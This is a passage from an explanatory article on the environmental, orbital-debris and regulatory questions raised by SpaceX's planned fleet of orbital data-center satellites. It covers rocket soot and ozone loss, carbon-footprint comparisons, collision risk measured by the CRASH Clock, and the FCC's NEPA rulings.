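The exhaust also contains black carbon, or soot, because some of the fuel doesn't burn completely. Starship's methane burns more cleanly than the kerosene in SpaceX's Falcon 9, but Starship burns far more fuel. Marais told Space.com that the two rockets could release similar amounts of soot per launch. Since Starship can carry more than eight times as much cargo, it would still release much less soot per tonne delivered.

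Rocket soot can stay in the stratosphere for about three years because there is no rain to wash it out. It also floats above the clouds, where it absorbs both incoming sunlight and sunlight the clouds reflect. In 2022, Marais and other researchers estimated that a kilogram of rocket soot traps nearly 500 times as much heat as a kilogram of soot from other sources.

Soot warms the stratosphere but shades the ground, so researchers don't know whether it would warm or cool the climate overall, according to EngineerIT's *Elon Musk is planning to build a solar data centre in space*. In a more recent study that Gizmodo covered, Marais and her colleagues found that soot from kerosene rockets had the largest environmental effect of all the pollutants from launches and re-entries. They based their forecast for 2029 on launch growth from 2020 to 2022, but launches grew even faster in the next two years.

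Soot can also harm the ozone layer by warming the stratosphere, which speeds up some of the reactions that destroy ozone. In a 2022 simulation, Chris Maloney and colleagues added 10,000 tonnes of rocket soot a year. Parts of the stratosphere warmed by 0.5 to 2°C, and the ozone layer thinned over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Researchers often assume that about 2 percent of a kerosene rocket's fuel turns into soot, which would be about 3 tonnes for a Falcon 9. If each Starship released as much, about 3,300 launches a year would produce the amount of soot in the simulation.

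*Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025), by Laura Revell and colleagues, simulates the effects of all types of rocket. With 2,040 launches a year by 2030, the simulated ozone layer thinned by 0.29 percent on average worldwide and by 3.9 percent over Antarctica in spring. With 884 launches, the worldwide loss was 0.17 percent. The damage came from soot and from chlorine, which solid-fuel boosters release. Starship has no such boosters, so scaling these results to the number of Starship launches would overstate the damage from chlorine. It could understate the damage from soot if Starship releases more soot than the average rocket in the simulation.

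A November 2026 study by Marais and Barker found that SpaceX's fleet could raise total launch emissions to more than 150 times their 2025 level. Launches would rise only about fifteenfold, so each Starship would have to emit about ten times as much as the average rocket does now, which is plausible given its size. They also estimated that returning Starships could produce as much nitrogen oxide in a year as a European country. They based this estimate on Space Shuttle data because SpaceX hasn't published the data they needed. They didn't calculate how much ozone the emissions would destroy.

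Even today's emissions are poorly known. Rocket propellant use has more than tripled since 2019, according to a talk by Moritz Herberhold of the German Aerospace Center that The Space Review covered. His team was still working out what the 2024 launches had released. *The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch (AIRL)* (2026), a white paper by an international group of scientists called the AIRL Working Group, calls for urgent measurements because the industry is growing much faster than anyone can assess its effects.

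### Ten times dirtier?

The best-known finding against orbit comes from researchers at Saarland University in Germany. Scientific American reported them as saying that an orbital data center could cause ten times the emissions of one on Earth, but their paper now shows a much smaller difference.

*Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (Ohs, Stock and colleagues, 2025) calculated emissions over a five-year mission in CO₂e, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Each kilogram that Starship launches, and that later burns up, causes 34.4 kg of CO₂e. Burning the fuel accounts for 18.9 kg and building the rocket for 2.3 kg, if SpaceX flies both stages 20 times. The other 13.2 kg come from nitrogen oxides that form during re-entry. For Falcon 9 the total is 51.7 kg. The researchers left out alumina because they had no reliable way to convert its effects into CO₂e, and they didn't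 count soot.

By these figures, a processor running at full power causes 1.6 times as many emissions in orbit as on the ground if it flies on Starship, and twice as many if it flies on Falcon 9. For computer memory, the difference is only about 10 percent.

The factor of ten probably comes from an earlier version of the calculation. *Orbital AI Computing* (Sarwar, Jiang and Chen, 2026) applied the Saarland team's 2025 software to two Nvidia computers, a large AI server and a small one for lightweight satellites. It found that they would cause 7 to 11 times as many emissions in orbit as on Earth. Its results imply 135 kg of CO₂e per kilogram launched on Starship, about four times the Saarland paper's current figure.

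The Saarland comparison also depends heavily on batteries. It assumes that the data center on the ground runs on its own solar panels and batteries, and that the one in orbit carries the same battery. The panels alone account for 6.3 grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour in orbit and 14 on the ground. Adding the batteries raises the totals to 52 grams in orbit and 34 on the ground, so orbital power goes from having lower emissions to having higher ones.

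A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit needs a battery only during its eclipse season. SpaceX's lower rings would spend at most 21 minutes in shadow at a time, and a satellite would need little more than a kilogram of battery per kilowatt to keep computing through that. The Saarland assumption is too pessimistic for the dawn-dusk half of SpaceX's fleet. It suits the satellites in the 30-degree shells better, because they would pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit.

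The paper also overestimates the output of solar panels. It counts all the sunlight that hits a panel in orbit as electricity, when real panels convert a fifth to a quarter of it, and it assumes similarly high output on the ground.

### Studies for and against

The Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy, called orbital data centers "climate madness". It examined Starcloud's proposed five-gigawatt design, which would need 500,000 Nvidia servers weighing 65,000 tonnes. It assumed that panels, radiators and other equipment would weigh at least three times as much again, and estimated that the design would need 2,000 Starship launches. Starcloud says it could do it with fewer than 200.

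At 3,500 tonnes of CO₂e each, the launches would cause 7 million tonnes of emissions. Running the same data center on the US grid would cause 13.5 million tonnes every year, and running it on a Nordic grid would cause almost none. The Carbon Trust's own figures therefore imply that an orbital data center would make up for its launch emissions in about six months if it replaced one on the US grid. The Carbon Trust concluded that it wouldn't come close to doing so before its chips wore out, which is true compared with a Nordic grid but not with the US grid.

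*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates that orbit would be cleaner. It describes a two-kilowatt computer that weighs 10 kg, including its solar panels. Launching it on Starship would release about 330 kg of carbon dioxide, while running it on gas power on Earth would release about 8,000 kg a year. The estimate omits emissions from building the rocket and from re-entry, and it assumes an extremely light design, at 5 kg per kilowatt.

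Forethought's conclusions are more mixed. It estimates that building and replacing an orbital fleet would emit 20 to 45 times less carbon than running data centers on gas power, and two to five times less than running them on solar power backed up by some gas. It expects data centers that run entirely on renewable power to be cleaner than orbital ones.

The European Union paid for a study called ASCEND, led by the space company Thales Alenia Space. The consultancy Carbone 4 worked out the conditions under which orbit would have the smaller carbon footprint, as it explains in *Are space-based data centers a key to decarbonizing the digital sector?* When Thales Alenia Space announced the results in 2024, it said Europe would first need a rocket with a tenth of the lifetime emissions of existing ones.

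The Innovation for Cool Earth Forum (ICEF), a clean-energy conference in Japan, released the newest assessment, its *Roadmap* (2026), in November. The lead author is David Sandalow. The roadmap covers effects on power grids, land and water, as well as risks to the climate and the night sky, and makes recommendations to governments and companies. One chapter covers greenhouse gases and soot, and another covers ozone, which makes sense because a carbon footprint doesn't measure ozone loss.

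### One kilowatt of computing

These studies disagree mainly because they assume different satellites, rockets and power grids. A calculation for one kilowatt of computing shows how much each assumption matters:

emissions per year = (m × e + p) / L

Here m is the mass launched per kilowatt, e is the CO₂e per kilogram launched, p is the CO₂e from making the solar panels and L is the satellite's life in years. The formula omits the chips because data centers in orbit and on the ground both need them.

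Mass per kilowatt is the hardest figure to pin down. Nvidia's server weighs about 13 kg per kilowatt. Adding panels like Starlink's and the heavier of Forethought's two radiator designs brings the total to about 36 kg. With the lightest parts Forethought considers, the total is about 17 kg. Musk's figure of a million tons for 100 gigawatts works out to only 10 kg per kilowatt. A 7.5-tonne, 270-kilowatt satellite, which is plausible for SpaceX, would weigh 28 kg per kilowatt.

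The base case in the table uses 30 kg per kilowatt, the Saarland figure of 34.4 kg of CO₂e per kilogram, and a five-year life. Panels wear out quickly in orbit, so by Forethought's figures a satellite needs 1.6 kilowatts of panels at the start to be sure of delivering one kilowatt after five years. Making those panels emits about 980 kg of CO₂e. Each of the other orbital rows changes one assumption.

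| Where the computing runs | CO₂e per kilowatt per year (kg) |
|---|---|
| Orbit, base case | 400 |
| Orbit, 10 kg per kilowatt (Musk) | 270 |
| Orbit, 52 kg per kilowatt (Carbon Trust) | 550 |
| Orbit, satellites last 2 years | 1,000 |
| Orbit, satellites last 10 years | 200 |
| Orbit, Starship loses its upper stage on every flight | 510 |
| Orbit, 76,000 tonnes of CO₂e per launch | 3,300 |
| Ground, Nordic grid | close to 0 |
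| Ground, solar and batteries (Saarland) | 300 |
| Ground, off-grid solar with several days of batteries | 540 |
| Ground, US grid | 2,700 |
| Ground, gas power | 4,400 |

In the base case, an orbital data center causes about a tenth of the emissions of one powered by gas, so Starcloud's claim is reasonable, though limited. Its emissions are also well below those of a data center on the US grid. A grid on the ground would have to emit less than about 46 grams per kilowatt-hour to be cleaner, and only the cleanest grids do.

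Orbit's emissions are much closer to those of solar power with batteries on the ground. The ground is cleaner by the Saarland figure, but a data center with no grid connection needs enough batteries to last through several cloudy days. Forethought estimates this takes 80 kilowatt-hours of storage per kilowatt, and making that many batteries causes a lot of emissions even if they last 20 years. Orbit could then have slightly lower emissions, contrary to what Forethought expects.

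The orbital figure depends on how long the satellites last. It would more than double if the chips became obsolete after two years. A ten-year life would cut it by somewhat less than half, because the panels would keep losing output. If SpaceX had to launch 40 percent more hardware to make up for failed chips, as Forethought assumes, the base case would rise to about 560 kg.

Changing the disposal plan would make less difference. *SpaceX's orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* infers from SpaceX's May filing that only about 40,000 of the 200,000 satellites retired each year would definitely burn up. If SpaceX moved all the others to higher orbits, the base case would fall to about 340 kg, not counting the extra fuel.

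None of these changes would make orbit worse than the US grid, but Andrew Wilson's estimate of launch emissions would. Wilson, who studies space sustainability at Glasgow Caledonian University, told Space.com that each Starship launch causes around 76,000 tonnes of CO₂e, more than 20 times the Carbon Trust's figure. Combining his estimate with the Carbon Trust's heavier satellites would put orbit at about 5,600 kg, worse even than gas.

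The carbon dioxide from Starship's fuel can't explain a number that large. Even with the emissions from building a Starship and throwing it away after one flight, the total is less than 10,000 tonnes. Soot and water vapor high in the atmosphere could plausibly account for most of the rest, though Space.com gives no breakdown.

Soot would also limit what SpaceX could gain from cleaner fuel. If the company made its methane from captured carbon dioxide with renewable power, it could cut launch emissions in the base case by more than half and bring orbit's emissions down to the Saarland figure for solar power on the ground. But the engines would still release as much soot.

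## Could the satellites collide and make orbits unsafe?

In their July petition, DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility warned that satellite collisions could set off a chain reaction. The risk depends mostly on how many satellites fail at heights where the air is too thin to bring them down. SpaceX has a good safety record with Starlink, but its data centers would be larger, and most would fly higher.

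### From one collision to many

Collisions in low Earth orbit typically occur at about 10 km a second. At that speed, a one-kilogram fragment carries as much energy as 12 kg of TNT, enough to shatter a one-tonne satellite. Other satellites would pass through the new debris within minutes, according to Universe Monitor's *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions*. Each breakup makes another more likely, and the process becomes self-sustaining once collisions produce fragments faster than air drag removes them.

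Air drag pulls debris down, but the air at 1,000 km is roughly 200 times thinner than at 500 km. Debris below about 500 km usually falls within years, while debris near 1,000 km can stay up for centuries. In 2007 China blew up one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and in 2009 an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, found that in June 2025 fragments from these two events still made up much of the densest band of tracked debris, at about 800 km.

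Thiele and colleagues cite simulations in which debris above 600 to 800 km would already keep multiplying in the long run. By one recent assessment, even Starlink's main shell at 550 km has passed that threshold because it holds so many large satellites. But this growth would take decades or centuries. The researchers compare the short-term effects of a major collision to those of the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Satellites would keep working in the orbit, but at a higher risk of damage.

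SpaceX moved 4,400 Starlink satellites from about 550 km down to 480 km to reduce the risk of collisions, according to Dataconomy's *FCC authorizes 7500 more Starlink satellites for SpaceX* (2026). Most of its data centers would fly higher, at around 700 or 1,000 km.

Longer satellites are also more likely to collide, and doubling a satellite's length roughly quadruples the odds. Two long, thin satellites that turn at random can hit each other if their centers pass within about 0.3 of their length. For a Starlink V2 Mini, which is 29 meters long, that distance is roughly 10 meters, giving a target area of about 300 square meters. For a data center satellite 72 meters long, it is about 22 meters, giving a target area of 1,500 square meters.

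Large panels are also hit by more small debris. A full SpaceX fleet would have about 800 times the total area of today's Starlinks. Tracking stations mostly follow objects larger than about 10 cm, so satellites can't dodge the smaller fragments, some of which can still disable them.

### The CRASH Clock

Satellites avoid most collisions by steering. Thiele and colleagues devised the CRASH Clock to measure how much satellites rely on this. It gives the expected time until two tracked objects would come close enough to collide if every satellite suddenly could no longer steer or control its orientation.

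The calculation treats satellites like molecules in a gas. The researchers divide low Earth orbit into layers 1 km thick, count the objects in each and assume that they move in random directions. For satellites of one kind in one layer, the formula is:

collisions per second = N² × A × v / 2V

The rate of possible collisions is N²Av/(2V), where N is the number of satellites, A is the target area, v is their average relative speed and V is the volume of the layer. Because N is squared, doubling the number of satellites quadruples the rate. The main Starlink shell had about 3,600 satellites in 18 billion cubic kilometers. With a target area of 300 square meters and a speed of 10 km a second, the formula gives one possible collision every 11 days in that shell.

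The full clock adds up all the layers and combinations of satellites, rocket stages and debris. A pass counts as a possible collision if two satellites come within 10 meters of each other, a satellite and a piece of debris within 5 meters, or two pieces of debris within 10 centimeters. When the researchers simulated the actual orbits instead of random ones, the number of close passes was within a factor of two of the formula's result.

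The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* stood at 164 days in January 2018, before SpaceX began launching Starlink satellites in bulk. In 2026 it fell from 3.8 days on 26 January to 3.0 on 20 March and 2.5 on 4 May, the latest value. A value of 2.5 days implies a one-in-three chance of a possible collision within 24 hours of operators losing control of their satellites. The chance would reach one half at 1.4 days, which the researchers suggest as the start of a danger zone, though they admit the threshold is arbitrary.

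Many of those passes would be near misses. When Thiele and colleagues roughly halved the distances for satellites, the clock's June 2025 value rose from 5.5 days to 23 days. The clock also omits debris too small to track, which on its own makes the value too high.

A complete loss of steering is unlikely, but partial losses happen. During a solar storm in May 2024, the upper atmosphere swelled and nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit maneuvered within three days. In such storms, errors in satellites' predicted positions can reach several kilometers, making it hard to know which way to dodge. Data centers at 700 to 1,000 km would encounter less drag than Starlink satellites do, but there would be far more of them to track.

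Half of SpaceX's planned fleet would fly in 30-degree orbits that constantly cross one another. For that half alone, the same formula gives a possible collision about every 20 seconds if steering stopped. But the satellites would stay in their planned formation for a while, so engineers would have some time to regain control.

### One percent of a million

A more realistic danger is that satellites fail one at a time. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed, 10,000 would drift uncontrolled. Working satellites could steer around them, but the dead ones could still hit each other.

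The table estimates how often two dead satellites would pass within 22 meters of each other, using the CRASH Clock formula. The estimates assume the satellites stay in the altitude bands SpaceX described in March. The longer time in each row leaves out the dawn-dusk half of the fleet, because satellites in the same ring travel together and meet more slowly.

| Share of the fleet that fails | Dead satellites | Time between possible collisions |
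|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 to 3 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4 to 9 months |
| 0.01% | 100 | 30 to 70 years |

By this estimate, a 1 percent failure rate at working altitude would be disastrous, even if only a quarter of the passes were actual collisions. At a rate of 0.01 percent, the dead satellites would be a minor danger to one another.

SpaceX appears to belong in the bottom row, with one inactive satellite out of more than 10,000 in orbit and over 20,000 satellite-years of experience. But drag has removed the satellites that failed earlier, and it wouldn't do so at 1,000 km. If 1 percent of each generation failed there and SpaceX replaced the fleet every five years, 40,000 failed satellites would have accumulated after 20 years, and collisions between them would be 16 times as frequent as in the top row.

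SpaceX's reliability seems to be improving. The FCC counted two disposal failures in the first year of the company's second-generation Starlinks and six in the first year of the original ones, according to Particle News' *FCC authorizes 7500 more Starlink Gen2 satellites lifting total to 15000*.

Releasing the data centers in low orbits first is a sensible precaution, but it can't screen out satellites that wear out or are damaged in their third or fourth year at 1,000 km. SpaceX says it is studying ways to reduce the risk from dead satellites as they slowly descend, and will calculate the collision odds once the design is further along. Whether its plan works therefore depends on how many satellites fail after they reach working altitude.

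### Does empty space make orbits safe?

SpaceX argued that its fleet would occupy only 0.005 percent of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. It would keep the satellites in bands no more than 50 km thick, which it said would leave room for several fleets of the same size.

SpaceX's arithmetic is right. The company drew a tube 1 km wide around each orbit and added up the volumes. Its March layout has 1,544 orbits, and a tube around one of them has a volume of about 36,000 cubic kilometers. Together the tubes fill 55 million cubic kilometers, or 0.005 percent of the total volume.

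But the result would be the same whether each orbit held one satellite or 100,000, because SpaceX counted orbits instead of satellites. It also compared the tubes with the whole range up to 2,000 km, even though the fleet in that layout would use only about 7 percent of it. The two satellites that collided in 2009 would have filled less than a hundred-thousandth of 1 percent of the same space.

The amount of empty space around satellites is a poor measure of collision risk because they move so fast. In the main Starlink shell, each satellite had about 5 million cubic kilometers to itself. A satellite with a target area of 300 square meters sweeps through about 260 cubic kilometers a day, so without steering it would hit another only once in about 50 years. But among 3,600 unsteered satellites, two would collide every 11 days.

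Confining satellites to narrow bands leaves other altitudes free but packs SpaceX's own satellites more tightly. In the March layout, the bands for the 30-degree orbits and the dawn-dusk rings overlap by about 11 km near altitudes of both 700 km and 1,000 km. SpaceX would have to keep the two groups at slightly different heights in these overlaps or time their crossings.

The later plan to split each ring in two adds another kind of crossing. If the two halves form an X, as Boley and colleagues infer, northbound satellites would meet southbound ones above the equator at a relative speed of about 15 km a second. Careful timing would let them pass through the gaps between one another, but a dead satellite could drift out of its slot.

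### Can a million satellites dodge?

SpaceX's stronger argument is that its satellites avoid collisions automatically. The company told the FCC in its Starlink status report that a satellite maneuvers whenever the chance of a collision is above 3 in 10 million. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, which is more than 300 times as high.

That caution partly explains why Starlinks made more than 355,000 avoidance maneuvers in a year (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). Most of these satellites would have missed each other anyway. If the risk in every encounter had been exactly at SpaceX's threshold for maneuvering, all the maneuvers together would have prevented about a tenth of a collision on average. The real number is higher because some encounters were much more dangerous than that. One expert quoted in the article expects that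 a working Starlink will eventually be in a collision.

Thiele and colleagues calculate that each Starlink satellite made about 36 maneuvers a year in late 2025. At that rate, a million data centers would make 36 million a year, more than one every second. SpaceX could avoid many of these maneuvers by arranging its own satellites so that they never come close to each other. It has much less control over how close they come to debris and other companies' satellites.

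Avoiding other companies' satellites requires accurate information from those companies. According to Altagrove's *SpaceX: 148,696 Starlink collision maneuvers in 6 months*, SpaceX complained in its filing for the second half of 2025 that some operators give wrong positions for their satellites or none at all. In 2019, a bug in SpaceX's own alert system also hid the rising risk of a collision, and the European Space Agency had to move a satellite out of a Starlink's way. Each maneuver also makes a satellite's position harder to predict, and one study found errors of up to 40 km immediately afterward.

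SpaceX shares its satellites' predicted positions about once an hour, which helps other operators. But if several companies fill the same dawn-dusk orbits, their automatic systems will also need a common rule for which satellite moves. Otherwise, two satellites could both move to avoid each other and still collide.

### The competitors' objections

Amazon and Viasat, which both compete with SpaceX, made some of the most detailed objections about collisions. Amazon shares a founder with Blue Origin, and Viasat sells internet service from satellites in much higher orbits.

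Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would block other companies' launches. SpaceX called this absurd. It said it had launched more than 10,000 Starlinks without seriously limiting launch times, and had moved some out of the way of Amazon's rockets.

Calling the satellites a "wall" is an exaggeration. By the CRASH Clock formula, a rocket that crossed SpaceX's two main bands in about two minutes without checking for satellites would have roughly a 1-in-40,000 chance of hitting one. But on average it would come within 5 km of one, so companies that want a wide safety margin would have to time their launches carefully. Satellites that climb slowly with electric engines would spend days or weeks in the bands and have to dodge other satellites repeatedly.

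Viasat argued that the fleet would crowd orbits and shut out other companies. It also objected to Starcloud's plan on safety grounds. SpaceX replied that both rivals had assumed unrealistic orbits and failure rates. It also asked the FCC to cancel Viasat's licenses over a separate radio-frequency dispute.

These companies' calculations could still be right even though the companies would gain from delaying SpaceX. Four days after dismissing Amazon's arguments, SpaceX sent Amazon's petition to the FCC and asked the agency to consider the same points against Blue Origin. Blue Origin accepted that several companies can share low Earth orbit. It asked the FCC to state in SpaceX's license that SpaceX has no exclusive right to any orbital shell. SpaceX said it had never claimed one.

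### NASA's questions

NASA's comments carry more weight because the agency isn't competing for the same customers. It also has astronauts and scientific satellites to protect, and it works closely with SpaceX.

On 4 March NASA told the FCC that it was unclear whether SpaceX's safety plans would work for such a large fleet. The petitioners quote NASA as writing that the company's promises on debris "cannot be considered viable". NASA also asked for the satellites' orbits and launch schedule, which it needs to work out when its own rockets could safely pass.

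NASA had similar doubts about the smaller fleets. Blue Origin had given little technical detail and no debris plan, so NASA couldn't judge whether the company's measures would protect spaceflight. NASA said uncertainty about Starcloud's fleet made future missions harder to plan. In all three cases, NASA objected mainly to missing information and did not calculate that the fleets would be unsafe.

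SpaceX called NASA's questions reasonable and promised to share launch schedules and details of how the satellites would climb and hold their positions. It said it already coordinates with NASA this way to protect the International Space Station.

SpaceX's application allows for three ways to dispose of old satellites: burning them up in the atmosphere, moving them to a higher orbit around the Earth, or sending them into orbit around the Sun. One of NASA's questions was how many satellites SpaceX would raise above 2,000 km, and when.

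By one reading of SpaceX's May letter, as many as 160,000 satellites a year might not burn up. If SpaceX parked a year's worth of these satellites between 2,000 and 2,500 km and they drifted in random directions, the CRASH Clock formula gives a possible collision about every 45 minutes. With a tenth as many satellites, it gives one about every three days. There is almost no air at that height to clear the fragments from a collision, and some would fly into orbits that dip below 2,000 km.

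Moving satellites into orbit around the Sun would avoid this but take much more fuel. Raising a satellite from 1,000 to 2,000 km requires a speed change of about 450 meters a second, slightly more than bringing it down does. Escaping Earth from 1,000 km requires at least 3,000 meters a second, and more than twice that with the low-thrust electric engines that many satellites use.

SpaceX must still give the FCC a debris plan for satellites above 600 km, a requirement that affects four of the six altitude bands in its license, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). Keeping the whole fleet below that height would largely solve the problem of dead satellites, because drag would bring most of them down within years, but nearly all of their metal would then end up in the atmosphere.

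## Who decides, and what has the US regulator decided?

The FCC approved SpaceX's fleet on 25 November 2026 in a 14-page order, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). The agency ruled that effects on the environment and on astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. No other US agency is clearly responsible for them either.

### Radio, rockets and cameras

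The FCC licenses the radio links a company needs to control its satellites, and since 2004 it has also required plans for limiting debris, but nobody in the US government approves a satellite as a whole.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and the return of vehicles built to come back intact, such as Starship. A satellite that burns up on reentry needs no FAA license for that reentry. When the FAA reviews what a rocket will carry, it leaves out anything that the FCC or NOAA regulates. NOAA licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth, so a data center or a mirror would need its permission only if it carried a camera capable of doing that.

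The Environmental Protection Agency doesn't restrict alumina or rocket soot as threats to the ozone layer, because US law on the ozone layer follows the Montreal Protocol, whose list of restricted chemicals includes neither.

The FCC's powers may be broader than it now claims. Congress told it to license a satellite only if doing so serves the public interest. The agency relied on this test for its debris rules, although debris has little to do with radio. When it licensed 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites in December 2022, it also required SpaceX to work with the National Science Foundation to limit harm to optical astronomy.

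But regulating brightness would be legally riskier for the FCC now than it was then, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

### A duty to look first

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Under NEPA, an agency can still approve a project that it finds will do serious harm.

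If an agency expects significant effects, it has to write an environmental impact statement. If it isn't sure, it can start with a shorter environmental assessment. For decisions that normally have little effect, it can adopt a "categorical exclusion" and skip both.

The FCC's exclusion dates from 1986 and covers nearly everything the agency does. The agency reasoned at the time that the telecommunications industry "does not generally raise environmental concerns", as quoted in the FCC's *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), a draft order released on 9 September. The exceptions show that the agency was thinking of towers. They include building in a wilderness area, filling wetlands, and putting high-intensity white lights on a tower in a residential neighborhood, but none covers bright lights in orbit.

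In November 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the FCC for applying this exclusion to large satellite fleets without documenting why. It recommended that the agency check whether such fleets significantly affect the environment, review the exclusion regularly, and explain what would count as an exception. The FCC agreed with the recommendations.

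Four years later, the draft order kept the broad exclusion. The FCC wrote that it lacked detailed evidence for changing its approach after 40 years. Dinah Bear, a former general counsel of the White House council that oversees NEPA, had warned that such a broad exclusion could hide effects the FCC had never considered. The FCC replied that decades of experience supported the exclusion, but that experience is mostly with towers and much smaller satellite fleets. Elsewhere in the draft, the FCC accepts that it might not have enough experience with some new kinds of activity to exclude them itself.

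Kuiper Systems, Amazon's satellite subsidiary, also wanted to keep the exclusion because it gives companies certainty. Amazon had asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's data centers, but it launches thousands of its own satellites and benefits from the same exclusion.

The 1986 rules left one way to force a review. Anyone could petition the FCC and argue that a particular license might significantly affect the environment. If the agency's staff agreed, the company had to prepare an assessment. DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility filed such a petition in July and asked the FCC to treat it also as a formal objection to each application.

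### "Entirely outside" the United States

SpaceX argues that NEPA doesn't apply to satellites at all. In 2023 Congress amended the law to exclude "extraterritorial" decisions, defined as those with "effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". In its March filing, SpaceX wrote that the law clearly doesn't apply to decisions "with effects located outside the United States", including operations solely in space. SpaceX left out the word "entirely", on which much of the dispute depends.

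A data center fleet in orbit would have some effects inside the United States. The satellites would leave streaks in images from telescopes in Arizona and Hawaii, and any damage to the ozone layer would affect Americans as well as everyone else. Some of the environmental savings that SpaceX claims over data centers on the ground would also occur in the United States.

Even a satellite in orbit may be under US jurisdiction. Congress used the word "jurisdiction" in this clause, and under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 a country keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers while they are in space. A collision between two American satellites could therefore count as an effect within US jurisdiction, though no court appears to have decided this.

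TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation of technology, argues from history instead. In *FCC Should Declare NEPA Doesn't Apply to Outer Space Activities*, its lawyer James Dunstan points out that Congress passed NEPA a few months after the first Moon landing, so legislators knew about spaceflight and could have mentioned it if they wanted the law to apply in space.

This argument is reasonable for damage to space itself, such as debris, but weaker for damage to the air and the night sky, because Congress wrote NEPA to protect the "biosphere" and told agencies to recognize that environmental problems are worldwide. In 1993 a federal appeals court in Washington applied NEPA to a waste incinerator that the National Science Foundation ran in Antarctica, which belongs to no country. The 2023 amendment would probably exclude a similar case today if all the effects stayed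 in Antarctica.

The FCC has a better argument, which doesn't depend on where the effects are. NEPA covers only actions that the agency determines are under "substantial Federal control and responsibility". John Neal of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, makes a related point in his *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order* (2026). He writes that the FCC's role in licensing satellites is properly limited to communications, and that its debris rules would stay in force.

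Those debris rules weaken the point about communications. The FCC sets a deadline for removing old satellites and rules on requests to move them to higher orbits instead of burning them up, so it helps decide how much metal ends up in the stratosphere. Yet it holds that the effects of that metal are not its responsibility.

### Do other agencies already review launches?

SpaceX also argues that an FCC review would be redundant because the FAA, NASA and the Space Force already study launches under NEPA. This is partly right for rockets. The FAA and the Air Force have reviewed Starship launches from Texas and Florida, and their decisions now allow a total of 145 a year. SpaceX would need further approvals to launch thousands, and opponents could raise concerns about soot and noise then.

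But these reviews deal with one launch site at a time, and they don't cover how bright satellites are in orbit or what happens to them when they burn up years later. The reviews may also become less thorough. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews for launch licenses wherever it could.

### What the courts decided

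SpaceX told the FCC that earlier rulings, "affirmed by the D.C. Circuit", supported its view that NEPA doesn't apply. The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears most challenges to FCC licenses. It has ruled for the FCC twice on Starlink, but neither ruling settles whether NEPA covers satellites.

In Viasat v. FCC (2022), Viasat challenged a decision that let SpaceX fly more than 2,800 Starlink satellites in lower orbits than it had planned. The judges didn't rule on the environmental question because they found that Viasat wasn't entitled to raise it. They held that the risk of a Starlink hitting one of Viasat's satellites was too speculative, and that losing customers to a competitor isn't the kind of harm NEPA exists to prevent.

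DarkSky International, one of the July petitioners, brought International Dark-Sky Association v. FCC (2024) under its former name. It had members who observe the night sky, so the judges did consider its case against the licensing of 7,500 Starlinks in 2022. The FCC had assumed for the sake of argument that NEPA applied, and concluded that the group hadn't shown effects serious enough to require an assessment. The judges found this reasonable, taking into account SpaceX's work to dim its satellites and the studies the FCC had cited on satellites burning up.

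The ruling helps SpaceX because it shows how much freedom judges give the FCC to weigh scientific evidence. It gives less support to a license for a million satellites, because the FCC's evidence covered far fewer satellites and predates the measurements of spacecraft metal over Alaska. In 2022 the FCC could also cite its condition on astronomy.

An older case is more useful to the petitioners, who cite it on the first page of their petition. In American Bird Conservancy v. FCC (2008), conservation groups had asked the FCC for a joint study of Gulf Coast communication towers, which kill migrating birds. The FCC refused, partly because the evidence was uncertain. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency had demanded too much proof, because its own rules required an assessment whenever a project "may" have a significant effect. The FCC finished a study of its tower program in 2012.

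The petitioners' evidence on ozone is uncertain, but under the 2008 ruling they would only have to show that a million satellites might damage the ozone layer.

### One study or five?

The single study the petitioners want is called a programmatic environmental impact statement. They argue that the effects of the fleets add up, and that a joint study would save the companies time because each could rely on it later. They also want the study to include Google's data centers if Google applies to launch its own.

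The Supreme Court supported this kind of study in Kleppe v. Sierra Club (1976), a case about coal mining on the Great Plains. The environmentalists lost because no plan for the whole region existed. But the justices wrote that when an agency is considering several proposals whose effects add up in one region, "their environmental consequences must be considered together". By July 2026 the FCC had five applications for orbital data centers, most for overlapping orbits.

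In its September draft, the FCC rejected this approach for all its licenses, over the objections of a group of state attorneys general. It deleted the word "cumulatively" from its rule and wrote that NEPA requires it to study only the project at hand. It relied on Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a railway that would carry oil out of Utah. The justices ruled that the railway's regulator didn't have to study the oil wells and refineries at either end.

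The comparison with the railway is imperfect because the regulator in that case had no power over wells or refineries, whereas the FCC licenses all five fleets. The justices also accepted that a project's own effects count even if they appear later or far away, and gave the example of pollution that drifts downwind. Metal from a satellite that burns up five years after launch looks more like drifting pollution than a separate oil well.

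Seven County would still make a lawsuit harder to win. The justices told lower courts to give agencies wide latitude over what to study and how deeply, and said that a flaw in a study doesn't automatically cancel the approval. The petitioners have a stronger case for requiring some study than for requiring one joint study of all five fleets.

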